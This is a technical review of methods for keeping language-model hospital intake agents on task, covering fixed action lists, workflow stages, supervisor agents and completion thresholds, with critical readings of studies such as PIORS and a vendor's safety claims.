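# Keeping a language model on task in hospital patient intake: fixed actions, workflow stages and supervisor agents

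## What intake requires and what counts as staying on task

Patient intake is the conversation before a medical consultation in which a hospital collects a patient's symptoms and history and directs the patient to the right place. A reception nurse or clerk usually handles it. Since about 2024, hospitals and university groups, many of them in China, have been trying large language models for this job. A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far. An *intake agent* is such a model together with the software around it. Current models can easily hold a polite medical conversation, but they need extra controls to stay on the narrow task of intake with patients who may be frightened, vague or keen to talk about something else.

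### From greeting to handover

On a first visit, the patient describes the problem, often in a few vague words. The intake agent greets the patient, records their name and age, and asks about the main complaint, how it began and changed, earlier illnesses, medicines and drug allergies. It then recommends a department (a step known as department guidance), asks whether anything else is unclear, and writes a summary for the doctor in the hospital's record system. On a follow-up visit, it can look up the earlier record and ask what has changed since.

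Designers differ on whether to take the detailed history before or after recommending a department. *PIORS* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which describes a reception system for Chinese outpatient departments, puts the history after the recommendation. *H-AdminSim* (Lee, Son and Choi, 2026), which describes a simulator of hospital front-desk work, puts the recommendation last. The order matters in practice because a patient who already knows where to go has little reason to stay and answer questions about an old operation.

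Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed intake conversations with a chatbot in a randomized trial of 2,069 patients and carers at two hospitals in western China (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*). Participants who used the chatbot on their own took about three and a half minutes and nine turns. The specialist then read the chatbot's report in about fifteen seconds.

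High patient demand explains much of the interest in using language models for intake. Tao and colleagues cite 4.26 billion hospital visits in China in 2023, 11.5 percent more than the year before, when only 59.2 percent of public hospitals offered appointments. Lee and colleagues report that large hospitals often process more than 10,000 patient requests a day, and that some of the staff who answer them have no formal medical training. Bao and colleagues write that reception nurses deal with nearly one case a minute.

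*Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) draws on 38,737 minutes of audio recorded at ten reception sites in Wuhan and Shenzhen. The recordings contained 35,418 cases, or 0.91 a minute. The rate varied a lot between desks. Internal medicine in Wuhan handled about three cases every two minutes, while the emergency desk in Shenzhen handled about one in the same time. About 14 percent of cases contained repeated questions and answers, and 7 percent contained negative emotion.

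Most of these cases were not intake, though. About 43 percent were administrative (where to get a blood test, how to print a record), 33 percent concerned which department to visit, and 21 percent were general health questions. A nurse who handles a case a minute takes almost no history. An intake agent that spends three and a half minutes with each patient therefore takes over existing work and also adds an interview that the desk never had time for. A hospital should compare the agent with the doctor's history-taking as well as with the nurse's work.

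### Why a role description is not enough

The simplest way to build an intake agent is to tell a model what its role is, and Bao and colleagues did almost exactly that for their baseline. Their prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the conversation, told the model it was a reception nurse who should help patients and guide them to the appropriate department, and listed the departments. With this prompt, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, chose the same department as the doctor for 72 percent of simulated patients. A scoring model rated the information GPT-4o gathered 2.16 out of 5.

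A model composes each reply from its instructions and the growing conversation. The patient's latest message can outweigh a one-sentence description of the model's role, since developers train general assistants to respond to whatever the user brings up. The word "help" covers home remedies as well as directions to cardiology. The prompt also doesn't specify how many questions are enough, what to leave to the doctor, or when the conversation is over, so the model handles these matters as a general assistant would.

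One of those habits is giving advice before asking for the information it depends on. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, gave three models four scripted patients and no instructions. In 9 of 12 conversations, the first reply included self-care advice. One patient reported throwing up and suspected food poisoning. All three models offered home care, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medicines. Later in the script, this patient turns out to have insulin-treated diabetes and to have skipped an injection, which together with vomiting raises the possibility of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency. The models gave early advice when the patient's opening message sounded harmless, but all three began with warnings and questions when it was "chest hurt". Each model met each script only once, so the counts show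 that early advice happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

Patients steer the model in other ways too. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product. When family or friends in the scenario played down the symptoms, recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly toward less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7). The evidence on patients simply wandering off the subject is less direct. Bao and colleagues tested with *simulated patients*, language models that act out a medical record and a personality, and let them bring up hobbies or daily life. A small general model did better with simulated patients low in openness to experience, and the researchers suspect that these patients digressed less.

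Models also struggle to know when to stop asking questions. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test of multi-turn consultations, attributes 30 percent of 943 failed consultations to questions the model never asked, such as those about family history when the disease was hereditary. In *AIPatient Arena*, Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on simulated patients drawn from critical-care records. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 4.99 out of 5 for its interviewing manner, but its omission rate for past medical history was 93 percent. A reader who skimmed such a transcript would find it professional despite the omissions. Nearly all the models left uncertain answers without follow-up more than 90 percent of the time.

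Asking more questions does not by itself fix this. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that some models asked several questions and still took a poor history, while others asked few and probably settled on an answer too soon. Clinicians who audited *MedRoundsQA* dialogues found repetition in 57 percent of the failed ones. Medical training is not enough either, since *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) found medically trained models that were strong at diagnosis but poor at inquiry. Most of these tests end in a diagnosis, which an intake agent should not give, so only the questioning carries over to intake. Niu and colleagues also capped the length of the interview, which explains some of the omissions they found.

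### Five goals

"On task" is too vague to test. Splitting it into five goals lets an evaluator use the transcript and the patient's record to judge whether the model met each one.

1. The agent names the right department. Bao and colleagues check this against the department that a human doctor assigned. The check is cleanest when only one department fits. It is harder within internal medicine, where, as Lee and colleagues note, the symptoms of different specialties overlap.
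2. The history is sufficient. This can mean enough to choose a department, or enough to spare the doctor the basic questions, and a hospital has to decide which it wants. The more demanding standard is worth a good deal: Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which the diagnosis after the referral letter and history agreed with the final one in 66 of 80 new patients.
3. Emergencies go to a human or the emergency department at once. Timing counts here as much as destination. An agent that completes a flawless history while a patient describes a heart attack has failed, and so has one that sends everybody to the emergency department. The ChatGPT Health evaluation gives a sense of the risk, since the product directed more than half of true emergencies to an assessment within 24 to 48 hours.
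4. The agent gives no individualized medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a management recommendation tailored to one patient. General information is allowed. Questions that Wan and colleagues recorded fall on both sides of the line: one patient wanted to know what COVID-19 is, another whether to continue antibiotics after five days of amoxicillin had brought no relief.
5. The conversation ends properly, with a department named, remaining questions answered or passed on, and a usable summary for the doctor. None of the 12 uninstructed conversations in the test by Hua and colleagues contained a structured summary. An agent can also miss this goal by circling on after everything is settled.

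A single overall score would hide most of this. Niu and colleagues compared their eight dimensions of consultation quality case by case and found every correlation below 0.13, so a good result on one said almost nothing about the others. (Part of that may come from scores so close to the maximum that they hardly vary.)

The goals also conflict. Each extra question asked for a fuller history delays the handover of any emergency the agent has not yet recognized. The ban on advice creates a harder conflict. Suppose the vomiting patient with diabetes says they plan to sleep it off. Telling them not to is a management recommendation tailored to one person, but staying silent would be indefensible. It is sensible to treat a warning against a dangerous plan as part of passing on the emergency. A builder should write that exception down, because a strict check for advice would otherwise penalize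 the safest reply.

Who reads the output also matters. The chatbot that Tao and colleagues tested writes a report for the specialist that includes preliminary diagnoses and treatment recommendations. The specialist reviews the report on the patient's own phone, so the patient may read it first and take a diagnosis meant for the doctor as advice.

### Three kinds of control

An *action space* is a fixed list of actions from which the intake agent must choose before writing each reply. Bao and colleagues use seven, including "symptom inquiry" and "department recommendation" but not diagnosis. Each choice is recorded, so an evaluator doesn't have to interpret the agent's prose to see that it moved to a recommendation after one question.

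*Workflow stages* divide the conversation into parts, each with its own goal, instructions and rule for when it is finished. The rule often refers to *required fields*, pieces of information that the agent must collect or mark as unavailable before the stage can end. An action space alone doesn't prevent an agent from closing the conversation too early, because closing is an allowed action. Stages address this problem. A simple version has two stages, like the inquiry and conclusion in Tao and colleagues' chatbot.

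A second language model can also follow the conversation. A *supervisor agent* advises the intake agent on what to do next, for instance by pointing out that nobody has asked about allergies. A *guardrail agent* checks each draft reply and can change it before the patient sees it. Designs with several agents are already the norm in medical research. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) found them in about 82 percent of 49 studies, although the layer that coordinates the agents was mostly incomplete.

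### Instructed and enforced control

Each of these controls can be *instructed* or *enforced*. An instructed control is text instructing the model to behave in a certain way. The model usually complies, but nothing stops it if it doesn't. An enforced control is program code outside the model that blocks violations. For example, the code can reject any action that is not on the list, or keep the next stage closed while the allergy field is empty.

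When Hua and colleagues added a short instruction to ask the most important questions first, address unsafe plans, choose the level of care and leave a summary, first replies with premature self-care advice fell from 9 of 12 to none, and structured summaries rose from none to 10 of 12. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medicines at the first turn. The instruction reliably changed the order of the conversation, but did not reliably bring out the most important fact in the case.

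Lee and colleagues measured the gap between the two forms in appointment booking. Their agent could either call a software tool that finds the earliest suitable slot or work out the slot itself from a timetable in its prompt. The prompt-based method did worse by up to 75.9 percentage points.

Booking suits code unusually well because a slot is either free or taken. No simple rule can determine whether a sentence amounts to medical advice. Software can force an agent to select "symptom inquiry" but cannot stop it from writing, under that label, that the pain is probably gastritis. Code can guarantee that a guardrail agent checks every reply, but the check still depends on a model following instructions. Enforcement is therefore strongest for required fields and the order of stages, and weakest for the ban on advice and for noticing an emergency that the patient describes in unexpected words.

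In PIORS (2024), Bao and colleagues at Fudan University and hospitals in Shanghai combined all three kinds of control: the seven actions, an intended order of service with a check for completeness, and a supervisor agent. They used the combination to generate simulated conversations for training a smaller model. Bao, Liu and colleagues published this method in *SFMSS* (2025), still without testing it in a real clinic.

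## Defining the actions the agent may take

Bao and colleagues based the agent's actions on the duties of a reception nurse, which they listed as recommending a department, collecting information for the doctor, answering administrative and basic medical questions, and making patients feel looked after. With guidance from clinical experts, they turned these duties into seven actions. Follow-up visits use the same seven action names, but three definitions change because the hospital already has a record of the problem.

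| Action | First visit | Follow-up visit |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom inquiry | Get the patient to describe the main symptoms | Ask how the symptoms have changed since the first visit |
| Medical history inquiry | Ask about past illnesses, medicines, drug allergies and the results of earlier follow-ups or referrals | Ask what is new in the history, whether the patient has kept to the treatment, and what examinations showed |
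| Department recommendation | Recommend a department from what the patient has said | Recommend a department from the first visit's record, usually the same one |
| Priority assistance | Handle emergencies, soothe the patient, offer quick help | Same |
| Medical question answering | Answer questions about the recommended department and related basic health matters | Same |
| Administrative question answering | Answer questions about procedures, examinations and locations, deal briefly with other non-medical remarks, then return to the choice of department | Same |
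| Conclusion and confirmation | Summarize the conversation and ask whether the patient has other concerns | Same |

Even small talk has a place on the list, under "administrative question answering".

The follow-up definitions may lead the agent to miss new symptoms. The agent starts from the old record because the earlier department is usually the right one. But if a patient returns to dermatology about a rash and has also developed chest tightness, an agent that asks only how the rash has changed may never learn about the chest tightness. A builder who adopts these definitions should add a question about new symptoms to every follow-up visit.

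### The three steps of a turn

Each time the simulated patient speaks, the software prepares the nurse's reply in three steps. For example, the patient might say that their stomach has hurt since yesterday.

1. An action selector, which is a language model with its own prompt, reads the conversation and the list of actions. It returns the name of one action in a format that a program can read. Here the sensible choice is "symptom inquiry".
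2. The nurse agent receives feedback from the supervisor agent and changes the action if needed. Had the selector jumped to "department recommendation", this is where the agent could go back to asking questions.
3. The model writes the reply. It works from the conversation, the chosen action and its description, the supervisor's suggestions and the patient's medical record. The prompt calls for plain, conversational language and no more than two questions at a time.

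The selector's prompt also attaches conditions to some actions. The agent should recommend a department only when the conversation contains enough information, and conclude only when department guidance is complete. It may skip the medical history if the patient seems anxious. These conditions are only instructions, so the selector can still recommend gastroenterology after one vague sentence from the patient.

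The third step would need changes before a hospital could use it live. Bao and colleagues generated training conversations from past visits, so they could give the model the patient's medical record and, in some turns, the correct department. A live agent has to work out both from what the patient says.

The captions of the two reply prompts in the PIORS appendix appear to be swapped, which matters to anyone copying the prompts. The prompt captioned for recommending a department, priority assistance and concluding has an instruction to avoid recommending specific departments, while the one captioned for asking and answering supplies the correct department. The opposite pairing makes much more sense, since the model needs the department when it recommends one and shouldn't reveal it while still asking questions. In SFMSS, the later published version, Bao and colleagues describe the same three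 steps but mention only one way of writing the reply, so their description doesn't show which pairing they ran.

### The label and the reply can disagree

The list limits which label the selector can choose, but the reply is still free text. Suppose the agent chooses "symptom inquiry" for the vomiting patient with diabetes from the previous section, then writes, "Take small sips of water and leave out solid food today. When did the vomiting start?" The label correctly describes the question, but the reply also gives home-care advice to a patient who may be in danger. A manager who checks only the log of actions would miss that advice.

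Bao and colleagues' description of the nurse's duties in PIORS rules out specific medical advice, but that rule is missing from the definition of "medical question answering" and from both reply prompts. One of the prompts also lets the model answer the patient's question or soothe them before carrying out the chosen action. This is polite, but a single reply can then perform two actions while the log shows only one.

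The label still has some effect, because the model reads the action's description just before it writes, but the size of that effect is unknown. Bao and colleagues scored department accuracy, information gathering, overall quality and length, and none of these scores measures whether the reply matches its label. A hospital could check this cheaply by having two clinicians read a few hundred replies without seeing the labels, mark every action each reply performs, and compare their marks with the log. They should mark medical advice separately, because advice given under another label is the mismatch most likely to hurt someone.

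### From free text to fixed wording

A hospital can close the gap by having the model write less of the reply itself. The loosest arrangement is the one in PIORS, where the model produces a label followed by free text. Because the text is unrestricted, the model can handle almost anything a patient says, but the hospital has the least control over the reply.

A stricter design uses a bank of approved questions. Clinicians write the questions in advance, so the model can't add advice to them and decides only which one to ask next. Gui, Zandi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Field Recovery*, built such a system for psychiatric intake at Johns Hopkins University. The clinicians they consulted asked for the restriction because they worried that a model writing its own questions might ask unsafe, inappropriate or misleading ones, though they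 accepted that it might sometimes learn more. The restriction also makes the system less responsive. If a patient mentions that her husband has just died, the model can only ask another question from the bank, unless somebody has written a reply for that situation.

Fixed wording extends the same idea to everything the agent says, including answers and warnings. Microsoft's *qa generative verbatim agent*, a template for general question answering, works this way. The model interprets the question and finds a matching article, and the software returns the article's text unchanged. Microsoft describes the risk of incorrect information as low, but the model can still choose the wrong article. Approved text about an upset stomach may be accurate but inappropriate for a vomiting patient who takes insulin.

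All of these designs depend on the model picking from the list. The strictest option therefore puts a program between the model and the patient. The model returns only an identifier, such as question 212, and the program displays the stored text for that identifier or rejects it if it isn't on the list. Some systems apply the restriction earlier, by blocking every word that would lead the model away from a listed option.

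Such a program guarantees that a clinician approved every question on the patient's screen, but it can't check whether a question was sensible to ask at that point.

Choosing which actions to allow matters as much as enforcing the list. PIORS includes a second agent that looks up and updates hospital records, and its prompt limits it to four database operations: read, create, update and delete. An intake agent has no reason to delete a medical record. Removing "delete" from the list and revoking the matching database permission protects records better than any instruction to be careful.

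Most hospitals will probably want a mixture of fixed wording and free text. Fixed wording suits emergency messages and questions where a small change in phrasing could change the answer, such as those about drug allergies. Free text suits the short acknowledgement before a question ("I'm sorry, that sounds painful"). Even one free sentence could contain medical advice, so a guardrail agent would still have to check it.

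### What one vendor publishes

Companies already sell this kind of control. In April 2025, Infinitus, which automates phone calls for American healthcare organizations, launched voice agents that talk to patients. HIT Consultant (2025) lists four safeguards for these agents, including a "discrete action space" that prevents hallucinated responses (statements the model makes up).

It is hard to tell how strict this action space is. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Infinitus adds hallucination-free AI voice agent for patients*, the company works with each customer to limit the topics the agent may discuss. Ankit Jain, the chief executive, credits the action space with making the model hallucination-free. Limiting topics can't do that alone, because a model can still say something false about a permitted topic. Infinitus makes a stronger claim in *Using AI to establish and maintain trust*,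 that the action space keeps every response "compliant, accurate, and tightly controlled". That would require controlling the wording as well.

Infinitus says in *Clinical evidence* that it removes the language model entirely when an agent has to give dosing information, contraindications or the most serious drug warnings word for word. It reports "complete SOP compliance", meaning that the agent always follows the standard operating procedure, but gives no count of calls or errors. The only result on the page is that more than 90 percent of members of a health plan rated their calls positively, but patients can be pleased with a call in which the agent got something wrong.

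Infinitus has also studied about 6,000 real patient calls, covering health risk assessments, cholesterol education and a two-question depression screen. *Evaluating patient-facing AI agents* describes patient surveys, clinical accuracy analysis, expert review and scoring by a model judge. The page contains no results, and readers have to request the report to see them. The company's public claim that the action space eliminates hallucinations is therefore published without an error rate. A hospital considering the product should ask how many replies fell outside the approved content, who counted them, and what the agent did when a patient said something nobody had planned for.

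### Fixed order or adaptive choice

Gui and colleagues provide data on the narrower question of whether an agent limited to approved questions should ask them in a fixed order or choose each one as it goes.

The question list began as 812 items from the intake materials of a large psychiatry department. Removing redundant, irrelevant or unusable items left 655 questions. Each interview allowed 20 questions to establish ten yes-or-no facts about the patient. GPT-4o played four simulated patients with depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, one of whom had current suicidal thoughts. Each patient appeared in five versions: their natural manner, and the four combinations of forthcoming or guarded with talkative or terse.

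The researchers compared three ways of choosing the next question. The random method drew any unused question from the bank. The fixed form followed an order based on psychiatric guidelines, with suicide risk near the start, then psychiatric history, medical history and social circumstances. In the model-chosen method, at each turn GPT-4o used the conversation so far and a list of the facts still missing to pick one of 40 randomly drawn questions. The researchers ran every combination five times, for a total of 300 interviews. A model judge then recorded which of the ten facts it could establish from each transcript.

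| Method | Accuracy, all patients | Accuracy, guarded and terse patients |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 51.7% | 26.5% |
| Fixed form | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Model-chosen | 95.4% | 89.0% |

On average, the random method missed nearly five of the ten facts, the fixed form missed one and a half, and the model-chosen method missed about half a fact. Almost all errors were omissions, and the facts the judge recorded were correct more than 98 percent of the time under every method. The model-chosen interviews averaged 18.3 questions, while the other two methods always used all 20.

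The fixed form scored about 92 to 93 percent with patients who behaved naturally or were forthcoming, but its score fell sharply when patients were both guarded and terse. The form asks one question about a topic and doesn't return to it if the patient deflects, whereas the model can try again with a differently worded question from the bank. Talkative patients helped even when they were guarded, because they let facts slip while discussing something else.

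Gui and colleagues conclude that clinical structure accounts for most of the improvement over random questioning, and adaptation for most of the rest. Their figures support this (33.1 points against 10.6), but no clinic would ask its questions in random order, so the comparison between the fixed form and the model matters more in practice. That comparison isn't quite a test of adaptation alone, because only the model received a running list of missing facts. The researchers had also merged near-duplicate questions when they built the form, so it had few ways to ask a question again. Adding one simple rule to the form, "if the patient gives no clear answer, try the alternative wording", might recover part of the difference with guarded patients, but the study didn't test this.

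The sample is small as well. Each figure for guarded and terse patients comes from 20 interviews with the same four simulated people. GPT-4o models played the patients, chose the questions and judged the transcripts. The study also didn't test a model that wrote its own questions, so it can't show how much information is missed, or how much safety is gained, by limiting the model to the approved bank.

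In the adaptive method, the 40 candidate questions at each turn are about 6 percent of the bank, so any particular question has roughly a 28 percent chance of never appearing over 20 turns. If only one question in the bank directly covers something vital, the model may never get the chance to choose it, or may get that chance only late in the interview. With the fixed form, suicide risk always comes up early. The average accuracy scores don't reflect this difference, because all ten facts count equally no matter when the agent learns them.

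This suggests a combined design for hospital intake. The agent should first ask a few safety questions in a fixed order, rephrasing any that the patient deflects. It can then choose freely from the approved list, with a running record of what is still missing. The completion rules for ending a stage can also use that record. It is uncertain whether the psychiatric numbers apply to general intake. Bao and colleagues worked with records from 36 departments, and a question bank covering all of them would need to be much broader than one for psychiatry.

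### How many actions, and what to do when none fits

No one has measured how many actions an agent should have. With seven, a selector can consider the whole list at every turn, and a nurse can read the log without a manual. Gui and colleagues had 655 options and could show the model only a sample. A longer list also has more overlapping entries, so the log starts to depend on arbitrary choices between near-synonyms.

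One workable rule is to give an action its own entry when the software or staff must do something different after the agent chooses it. "Department recommendation" qualifies because the software should record the department. The two inquiry actions qualify if they fill different parts of the record. By the same rule, PIORS should also have an action for handing the conversation to staff, which none of its seven definitions covers. A patient may ask for a person, make a complaint, or turn out to be asking on behalf of someone who isn't there.

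The selector in PIORS must choose exactly one of seven actions. When none fits, it has to pick the closest one, and the log doesn't distinguish that choice from a good match. Adding a "none of these" option would make such cases visible. Choosing it should also trigger a next step, such as one clarifying question and then a transfer to a nurse. Fierce Healthcare reports that Infinitus' agents can alert a human when a question is out of scope.

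The opposite danger is that the agent picks "none of these" too often and sends the desk work it was supposed to take over. A hospital should track how often the agent picks this option and read those conversations. If many of them concern the same subject, the list needs a new action.

The program also needs a default for technical failures. The selector may return a misspelled action, two actions or nothing. The program can query it once more and, if that fails, pass the patient to a person. It should not default to "symptom inquiry", because the unreadable answer might have indicated an emergency.

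### Splitting "priority assistance"

Bao and colleagues define "priority assistance" as handling emergencies, soothing patients and offering quick help. These need very different responses. A patient with crushing chest pain needs staff within moments, while someone nervous about a blood test needs a kind sentence before continuing the interview.

Combining emergencies and emotional distress in a single "priority assistance" action makes the action hard to use. If the software alerts a nurse whenever the agent chooses it, every nervous patient will trigger an alert, and staff will soon learn to ignore them. If the software sends no alert, a patient in an emergency gets only a sympathetic reply. The log also doesn't show whether the agent chose the action for a heart attack or a worried parent. Bao and colleagues don't report how often their simulated nurse chose the action or how often it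 was the right choice.

Soothing probably doesn't need its own action, because it is a way of speaking that can accompany any of the other actions. One of the two reply prompts already tells the model to show empathy and to simplify its questions when the patient seems anxious, and a builder can add the same instruction to the other.

The emergency action should then be separate from the other actions and more strictly controlled. When the agent selects it, the software should alert staff, show the patient fixed wording about where to go, and stop the ordinary questions. The fixed wording can also warn the patient against a dangerous plan, a warning that the ban on medical advice has to allow. Separating the action won't stop the selector from missing some emergencies, especially when patients describe them mildly. But it lets a hospital count the misses, because every emergency in a test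 set should lead to one specific entry in the log.

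## Dividing the interview into stages and deciding when each is complete

Workflow stages are meant to keep an agent from ending an intake interview too early, for example before it has asked about drug allergies. The interview might have one stage for the current problem, one for earlier illnesses and allergies, one for the hospital department and one for closing. Google's research system AMIE uses five phases. The agent stays in each stage until that stage's completion rule is met.

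Dividing the interview into stages is easy because medical schools already teach history-taking under standard headings, which most designs borrow. Deciding when a stage is complete is much harder. In some systems the model that asks the questions decides, in others a second model scores its progress, and in others a program checks a record for gaps.

### The model ends the stage itself

The simplest completion rule is one sentence in the prompt. *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule in a simulated psychiatric clinic, built from 1,193 de-identified patient records to test how well models do a psychiatrist's job. In the history stage, the prompt tells the model to keep talking to the patient until it determines that it has collected enough information, and then to output only a fixed marker. When software detects the marker, it starts the next stage, in which the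 model recommends examinations.

The code enforces only the order of the stages. The prompt doesn't define "enough", and the interview moves on whenever the model writes the marker, whether that is after three questions or thirty.

Yang and colleagues measured what share of the facts in each patient's record came out in the interview. Psychiatrists and psychologists uncovered 82 percent and trainees 78 percent. GPT-5.5 uncovered 69 percent, the medical model Baichuan-M2 51 percent, and nine other models between 19 and 43 percent. Early stopping can't explain all the missed facts, since a model can also ask questions that uncover little. GPT-5.5 covered 85 percent of the facts about the main complaint but only 56 percent of those about the patient's mental state, so it seems to have neglected a topic that is central to psychiatry.

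Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, isolated the stopping decision better. They assembled 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. The medical ones came from decision trees in clinical guidelines and textbooks. For most problems, they knew exactly which facts were missing, so they could calculate whether a model had enough information when it stopped asking.

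Models often noticed that something was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. Telling them the correct number barely improved their choice of what to ask about, which suggests that an instruction such as "ask at least six questions" would help little. Persistence helped more, as models that began with a wrong question but kept looking for relevant facts ended up with enough information nearly as often as models that began well.

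High accuracy in choosing a department is poor evidence that the history stage ended at the right time, because an agent can choose correctly before it has gathered enough information. Huang and colleagues point to MediQ, an earlier medical test in which a mid-sized model answered roughly 60 to 70 percent of cases correctly from the incomplete opening information alone. An intake agent may similarly guess cardiology from "my chest feels tight" and hand over a nearly empty history.

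When an interview ends also depends heavily on which model conducts it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Individual*, tested a range of models on simulated outpatients from 24 departments. GPT-4o finished after 4.6 turns on average, DeepSeek-V3.2 after 20.5 and Gemini 2.5 after 30.0, which was probably the turn limit. If a hospital replaces the model behind its agent, interviews may become several times longer or shorter, even with the same prompt.

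Some designers put limits around the model's decision:

- In *ProbMedTOD* (2026), a history-taking system, the model chooses at each turn whether to continue or end. Its prompt forbids ending before five questions and allows no more than 60.
- In the test that *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the model writes a tag when it considers the evidence sufficient. After ten turns the simulated patient stops giving information and the model has to answer with what it has.
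- Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Is Not All You Need*, let a model decide when to leave each stage of a mental health conversation. Code moves it on after five turns in a stage, or sooner if all three of its draft replies repeat something it has already said.

An upper limit on a stage's length doesn't prevent the model from ending it too early. In the system that Chandra and colleagues built, the information-gathering stage averaged 7.6 messages with OpenAI's o1 and 3.9 with DeepSeek-R1 under the same code, counting both sides of the conversation. A lower limit helps a little, but a model can meet it without covering other topics, for example by asking five questions about the same headache.

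Upper limits on turns address the opposite failure, in which the model keeps asking questions without gathering new information. *Format Inertia* (2025) describes a pre-consultation model that asks in the fourth turn when the patient began to feel ill, then asks again in the tenth. A turn limit eventually ends that conversation, but it would also end one in which the model was about to ask about allergies.

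A separate model can also decide when to stop asking questions. *CaRT* (2025) describes one trained only to read a medical conversation after each answer and decide whether to end it. It made better decisions than the same model without this training or with ordinary fine-tuning, and than a rule of always asking a fixed number of questions. However, it was trained for diagnosis, where the conversation can end once there is enough information to name the disease. Intake also has to record facts that may not help with the diagnosis, such as a penicillin allergy, which may be the most important item in the handover.

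### A second model scores progress

*From Passive to Proactive* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) divides intake into four tasks, three of which have subtasks. The model that talks to the patient does not decide when a task is complete.

| Task | Subtasks |
|---|---|
| Department guidance | Main department; sub-department |
| Present illness | Onset; main symptoms; progression; accompanying symptoms; examinations and treatment so far; general condition |
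| Past history | Diseases; vaccinations; operations and injuries; blood transfusions; allergies |
| Chief complaint | None (the system keeps revising a short summary as it learns more) |

None of the 13 subtasks covers the medicines a patient takes regularly, so the completion rule can't ensure that the interview covers them. The system has a place for treatment of the current illness, but a patient's insulin would come up only under past diseases, if at all.

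The system has eight agents, each a language model with its own role. Two are used only for testing, one to play the patient and one to grade the results. The other six handle each turn as follows.

1. The Recipient adds the patient's latest answer to a written record.
2. If department guidance is still open, the Triager proposes a department.
3. The Monitor gives each unfinished subtask a score from 0 to 1, according to whether the information makes clinical sense and how complete it is.
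4. Subtasks that reach 0.85 drop off the list of pending subtasks.
5. The Controller picks the next subtask from those that remain, weighing their priority against what the patient has said.
6. The Prompter turns that choice into an instruction, and the Inquirer writes the question.

The fourth step is the completion rule, and Yu and colleagues write it as a formula:

$$T_P^{k+1} = \{\, t \in T_P^{k} : S(t) < 0.85 \,\}$$

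Here $T_P^{k}$ is the set of pending subtasks at round $k$, and $S(t)$ is the Monitor's score for subtask $t$. If onset scores 0.9, main symptoms 0.6 and progression 0.3, onset leaves the set and the Controller chooses between the other two. When the set is empty, the system moves to the next task.

Because the rule builds each new set of subtasks from the previous one, a subtask that has left the set can never return. For example, a patient might deny any operations and then, while describing pain near an old scar, remember having an appendix out. The Recipient can still record this, but nothing sends the agent back to ask about it. The Triager also stops working once department guidance is complete, which happens before the past history, so an old heart attack that emerges later can't change the patient's department. Having the Monitor rescore every subtask once before the conversation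 closes would fix most of these problems.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on 1,372 records from a Chinese website where users share de-identified cases. Each conversation could last up to 30 rounds. When the Controller chose the order, completion across the 13 subtasks reached 98.2 percent by about round 25. With a fixed order based on clinical importance, it levelled off at 93.1 percent. Gui and colleagues also found that choosing psychiatric questions adaptively worked better than using a fixed form.

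A subtask counts as complete when the Monitor gives it a high enough score, so a more generous Monitor would raise the 98.2 percent completion figure even if the records contained no more information. The grading agent offers a more independent check, because it compared the finished records with the originals. The three small open models that Yu and colleagues tried had average scores from 3.74 to 3.99 out of 5, which is decent but well below what "98 percent complete" suggests.

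Eighteen doctors also rated a sample of 40 cases and gave the written histories average scores between 4.48 and 4.69 out of 5. They saw only five of the 20 turns in each conversation, so they could judge whether a history read well but often not whether it was true. In one case that Yu and colleagues print, the system asks a patient who has had neck pain for half a month what happened when the pain started, and the patient describes a sharp cramp "that night". The finished record dates the cramp to one day ago. It also states that the patient has no known drug or food allergies, though the printed turns contain no question about them. The omitted turns may explain both, but all nine doctors who rated this case gave its histories 4 or 5.

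The system's department guidance matched the record's label in 87.0 percent of cases across nine main departments and 80.5 percent across 35 sub-departments. Accuracy was already 83.0 and 75.4 percent at the first of four refinement steps. Psychiatry had the lowest accuracy, 65.2 percent, mainly because the system sent psychiatry patients to neurology. Ophthalmology had the highest, 94.8 percent, but only about four of the records were from that department.

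The way Yu and colleagues chose the records probably inflates these numbers. They started with 8,172 and removed incomplete or duplicated ones, which left 2,263. Their own department-prediction model then labelled each record. If its label matched the existing one, the record stayed in the test set, and medical professionals reviewed only the mismatches. This favours cases that are easy for a model. It also keeps any record where the existing label was wrong and the model made the same mistake, so the system is marked correct if it repeats the error.

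The framework's safety rules are weaker than its scheduling. The Recipient's and Inquirer's prompts prohibit inventing medical information, asking leading questions and hiding uncertainty. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing enforces these rules and that no layer checks a question before the patient sees it. As in PIORS, the framework controls the topic of a question but not its wording.

### Setting the threshold

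Yu and colleagues chose 0.85 after preliminary experiments and advice from clinicians, but did not systematically test other values. This value determines how the agent treats every partial answer.

Suppose a patient says, "I'm on a pill for my heart," and a monitoring model scores the medicines topic at 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, the topic closes and the doctor doesn't learn whether the pill is a blood thinner. With a threshold of 0.85, the agent rightly asks for the pill's name. But many patients don't know the names of their pills. If this patient doesn't know it and the score stays at 0.7, the agent has to keep asking until it reaches the turn limit or the patient gives up.

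A threshold that is too high thus makes the agent repeat itself, which leaves less time for the rest of the interview. The agent may reach the turn limit with detailed information about symptom onset but without having asked about allergies. If the threshold is too low, conversations are short and pleasant but leave out information, and nobody complains until a doctor needs a missing fact.

Small errors also add up across a long list of subtasks. If the monitoring model wrongly closes each subtask 5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, at least one of 13 subtasks would close too early in about 49 percent of interviews (1 − 0.95¹³), leaving those patients' histories incomplete.

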